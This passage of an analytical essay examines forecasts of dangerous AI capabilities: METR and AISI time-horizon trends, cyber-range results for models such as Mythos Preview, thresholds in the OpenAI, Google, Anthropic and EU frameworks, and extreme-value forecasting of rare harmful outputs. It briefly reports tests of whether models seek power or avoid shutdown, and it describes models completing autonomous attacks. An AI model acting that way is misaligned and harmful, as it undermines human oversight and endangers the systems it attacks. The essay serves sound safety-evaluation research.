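The largest disagreement about levels is between extrapolated horizons and performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons that forecasters extrapolate from the ECI with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

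Some of that gap comes from the conversion between scores. In November, METR's longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours at 50% success, not at 80%. Converting this to an 80% horizon gives 8.7 hours with Ord's model and about 5 hours with the ratios from METR's corrected analysis of Opus 4.6. The extrapolation was therefore three to six times too high even as an estimate of METR's own metric. The conversion doesn't explain the remaining gap, a factor of roughly 23 to 43.

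Much of this probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test of AI abilities. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

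Naam also considers the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant failure rate, this makes the 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

A fixed share of impossible tasks would not slow the growth of the 80% horizon, however, because that horizon would remain a constant fraction of the agent's horizon on the possible tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is the more serious part of his case because forecasters extrapolate from that growth, but four months at one company is a short record for estimating a growth rate.

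## What this means for forecasts of dangerous capabilities

A forecast of a dangerous capability predicts when a model will pass a threshold at which its developer or a regulator requires safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so the developer needs warning before a model reaches the threshold.

A forecast of dangerous capabilities needs one more step than a forecast of benchmark accuracy. After extrapolating the proxy metric and converting it to a test score, the forecaster must judge what that score implies about harm outside the test. Backtests on existing models can check the extrapolation and the conversion but not this judgment, because many dangerous-capability thresholds concern harms that have no precedent.

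### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

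To detect these levels, OpenAI runs automated tests that it describes as proxies. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the level. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence. The framework does not specify the tests or the scores for cyber capability. OpenAI also promises extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but does not explain how it would make that forecast.

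Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers cyber attacks and relies on what Google calls early warning evaluations. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to show when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment, so each threshold is a short-term forecast. Google may lower the threshold or test more often if progress is too fast for the existing buffer, but the framework does not name a metric for measuring progress.

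Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. One way to meet its most quantitative threshold, which concerns automated research, is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of that automation. The policy does not specify how to measure capabilities, so the choice of metric could decide whether the threshold is met. The choice of trend line matters too, as the dispute over METR's chart of Anthropic's progress showed.

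The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most explicit about forecasting. The code is voluntary and offers developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

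Under the code, each company chooses its own metric, so one signatory could base its dates on a time horizon and another on an expert survey. Outsiders may be unable to compare these dates, because signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and not to the public. OpenAI's public summary, *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the company's risk tiers but gives no dates.

The AI Act uses training compute as a simple proxy, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, when they cannot yet test the model's capabilities. But the experts who led the drafting of the chapter warn that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years, whereas they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. They suggest that the Commission raise the threshold or consider thresholds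 based on capabilities.

### One cyber skill under three scores

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the best evidence on trends in cyber capability. In its 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon using self-contained tasks in which models must find and exploit security weaknesses.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

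A forecast of when models would reach an eight-hour horizon could have been more than a year too late. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, which gives a date around the end of 2028 at the November rate and August 2027 at the February rate. But by the time of the post, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human times for them.

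AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single past model therefore determines the trend, but this check cannot establish whether the next models will follow it.

The horizon also depends on how much text AISI lets a model process. AISI caps this at 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a cap the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In a separate experiment, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and recent models gained the most from larger budgets. The cap therefore lowers the measured horizons and probably makes the trend look slower than it is.

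That experiment used cyber ranges, which are small, undefended simulations of company networks. The model starts with access to the network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, so AISI can report either the average number of steps a model completes or how often it completes the whole attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

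An invented example shows how these scores relate. Suppose a model has the same probability of getting each of the 32 steps right, and its first mistake ends the attempt. The chance of a mistake roughly halves from each row of the table to the next.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Whole attack completed | 80% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 2.1 |
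| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 4.4 |
| 97.5% | 21.7 | 44% | 8.8 |
| 98.75% | 26.2 | 67% | 17.7 |

The horizon doubles with each row, which takes about 4.7 months at AISI's February rate. The average number of steps completed rises from the start, but by smaller amounts as it approaches 32. The full completion rate rises from 3.4% to 44% in about nine months. With ten attempts per model, an evaluator would most likely see no full completions in either of the first two rows.

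Ten attempts per model are also too few to compare two models. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, a gap of at least three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The average number of steps completed uses more information from each attempt, but it depends on how the designers divided the attack. Splitting an easy stage into five steps would raise every model's score without making any model more dangerous. If step 20 were so hard that no model could get past it, the average would stay below 20 until one did, and might then jump.

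Scores on shorter security exercises can rise too quickly for a useful trend. On one set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which models search for hidden text in vulnerable systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Another gain of 49 percentage points would exceed 100%, and another gain of the same size in log-odds would give 96%. Either way, the test would soon be too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability, without waiting for a forecast of which one would.

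### Rare failures at deployment scale

The risk of some harms depends mainly on how often a model does something it can already do. If a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests will probably miss it, but a popular service handles billions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures from a continuous score called the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour when the model answers it once.

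Most of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = K / n^c

where K and c are constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They fit it to only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, so that ordinary prompts do not affect the result.

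Suppose that Q(100) is 0.0001 and Q(1,000) is 0.001. Then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.75. Two more such increases give 3.89 for 100,000 prompts, so the most effective of them should succeed about 2% of the time (e^(−3.89)), compared with 0.1% for the most effective of 1,000.

In the main experiments, the harmful behaviour was giving information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance and used small samples of them to predict results for much larger samples. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the prompts. The table converts the average errors into the factor by which a typical forecast was off.

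| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the large sample | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, predicted from 1,000 prompts | 20 | 320 |

The tail method is clearly better, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. The errors also varied widely. In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The same forecasts look excellent when judged by average absolute error, which was below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

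Jones and colleagues also needed a proxy for harm, and in most experiments they used the probability of one fixed sentence containing dangerous information, or of a key word within it. These probabilities take little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The typical forecast then missed by a factor of only 1.5, and 75% of predictions about whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time were correct. These results are not directly comparable with those from the other experiments, because this one used smaller samples and left out substances for which a test of 100 prompts had already found an effective prompt.

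The method also forecast misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about whether an assistant would seek power or avoid being shut down. When no prompt in the test had made the model favour the harmful option, forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The improvement was much smaller than for the dangerous substances.

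A developer who looks only for highly effective prompts can still miss a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that prompts in real use resemble those in the test. Attackers adapt their prompts to the model, so the true tail may be worse than forecast. The experiments also extrapolate at most about a thousandfold. They predict how one model behaves with more use, so a developer would have to repeat the test for a more capable model.

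### Early warning and all-or-nothing harm

People who favour smooth proxies for dangerous capabilities point out that partial success usually comes before full success, as in the 32-step example. Elicitation probabilities can also reveal a risk before a harmful answer appears in any test. A developer who waits for the first complete success may have only months to prepare.

The opposing view is that harm often requires every step to succeed, just as Barak's athlete has to clear the whole hurdle. An attack that fails at step 31 may achieve nothing. OpenAI's definition of Critical also requires a model to succeed against many well-defended systems, and to do so without help. A model could improve steadily on undefended practice networks and still fail against a company that monitors its systems. AISI acknowledges that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any given threshold or how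 well these skills will work against defended systems.

The all-or-nothing view is too strict for some attacks. Someone who can try ten times with a 30% chance of success each time will succeed at least once 97% of the time, if the attempts are independent. This is an argument for using pass@k as the target metric. But a failed attack on a real network may alert its defenders and make the next attempt harder. A human expert can also take over when a model gets stuck, so the average number of steps the model completes may predict harm better than how often it completes the whole attack. The right target metric therefore depends on who the attacker is and how a failed attempt affects later ones.

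Proxies seem more useful for showing that a model is below a threshold than for confirming that it has passed one. If a model cannot do a simple task that every serious attack requires, it is probably below the threshold, but success on that task proves little. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its governance framework. A poor result is reassuring only if the evaluators got the best performance they could from the model, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on capability.

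On this evidence, smooth proxies are good enough to justify starting to prepare, but not to predict precisely when models will reach a threshold defined by real attacks.

### How much an early or late forecast costs

Some forecasts predict the training compute at which a model will pass a threshold. Differences between them translate into time as follows:

years = ln(ratio of the two compute forecasts) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute)

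If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold disagreement about compute equals 3.1 years of growth. The gap is shorter if developers also learn to use compute more efficiently. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, so "effective compute" grows ninefold and a hundredfold disagreement equals 2.1 years. In the study by Mlodozeniec and Frei, equally good fits of one formula for loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, or 1.8 to 3.3 years at 4.5-fold growth. A cyber horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would grow about two-hundredfold in three years.

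Being early and being late do not cost the same. If the forecast date is too early, the developer pays for safeguards before they are needed and may delay a useful model. If it is too late, people can use a dangerous model without those safeguards. Suppose that each month of being early costs E and each month of being late costs L. The expected cost is lowest if the developer is ready by the date at which

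probability that a model has already passed the threshold = E / (E + L)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the developer should be ready by the date at which the probability that the capability has arrived is only 10%. The table assumes a best estimate of 24 months from now and uncertainty that follows a bell curve.

| Cost of a late month | Ready in, if the standard deviation is 6 months | Ready in, if it is 12 months |
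|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | 24 months | 24 months |
| 9 times as much | 16 months | 9 months |
| 99 times as much | 10 months | Already |

The choice of proxy therefore affects the plan even if every proxy gives the same central estimate. A forecaster who reports only the best-looking proxy may put the standard deviation at 6 months when it should be 12. In the second row, a developer who relies on that forecast would be ready about seven months too late. The same reasoning applies to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Their tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. They would like to remove the remaining bias toward overestimates, but if underestimates are much more harmful than overestimates, a developer may prefer to keep some of that bias or even add more.

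Preparing early has costs too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. If that argument is right, E is larger than the cost of delayed sales, and the best date to be ready is later. Neither the companies nor the EU publishes an estimate of either cost.

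### Safety margins and repeated testing

A developer can avoid long forecasts by testing often and acting before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run its early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The developer then has to predict only how much a score could rise before the next test and while it builds safeguards:

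alert level = threshold ÷ 2^((time between tests + time to prepare) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer sets its cyber threshold at an 80% horizon of eight hours and tests every six months. None of the four frameworks uses such a number, but the example makes the size of the margin easy to see.

| Time to prepare safeguards | Alert level if horizons double every 8 months | Alert level if they double every 4.7 months |
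|---|---|---|
| None, because they are ready | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 9 months | 2.2 hours | 53 minutes |

If safeguards are already in place, the change in AISI's estimate between November and February makes a modest difference to the alert level. If the safeguards take nine months to build, the developer has to look 15 months ahead, and the faster rate cuts the alert level by more than half. Repeated testing therefore removes most of the need for forecasting only if the developer prepares safeguards in advance. The margin must also cover errors in the test. If the measured horizon could be half the true one, the developer should halve the alert level again.

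The EU code requires a safety margin that accounts for several such errors, including capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It does not specify how large the margin must be. Anthropic's testing method once included a sixfold buffer, but in 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change performance. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the exact size of the buffer.

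Anthropic also used compute to decide when to test again. Under the 2024 policy, it repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pretraining. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it quadruples in about 7.6 months. A cyber horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would triple in that time. A fixed compute interval therefore allows more progress in skills that are improving faster.

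Compute is also an incomplete trigger, because models can improve without much more of it. AISI first tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the later version did better on cyber tasks without being a new model release. Larger token budgets and better software around a model can also raise its performance after training. The EU code allows for this by suggesting several triggers for lighter tests, including elapsed time, training compute, the compute used to run the model, and wider user access. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

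In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, an upcoming model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At short notice, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, which makes sense when responding late would do much more harm than responding early. But some of the internal work did not yet have the required controls when the test results came in, so the company was relying on detection when an earlier warning would have given it time to prepare.
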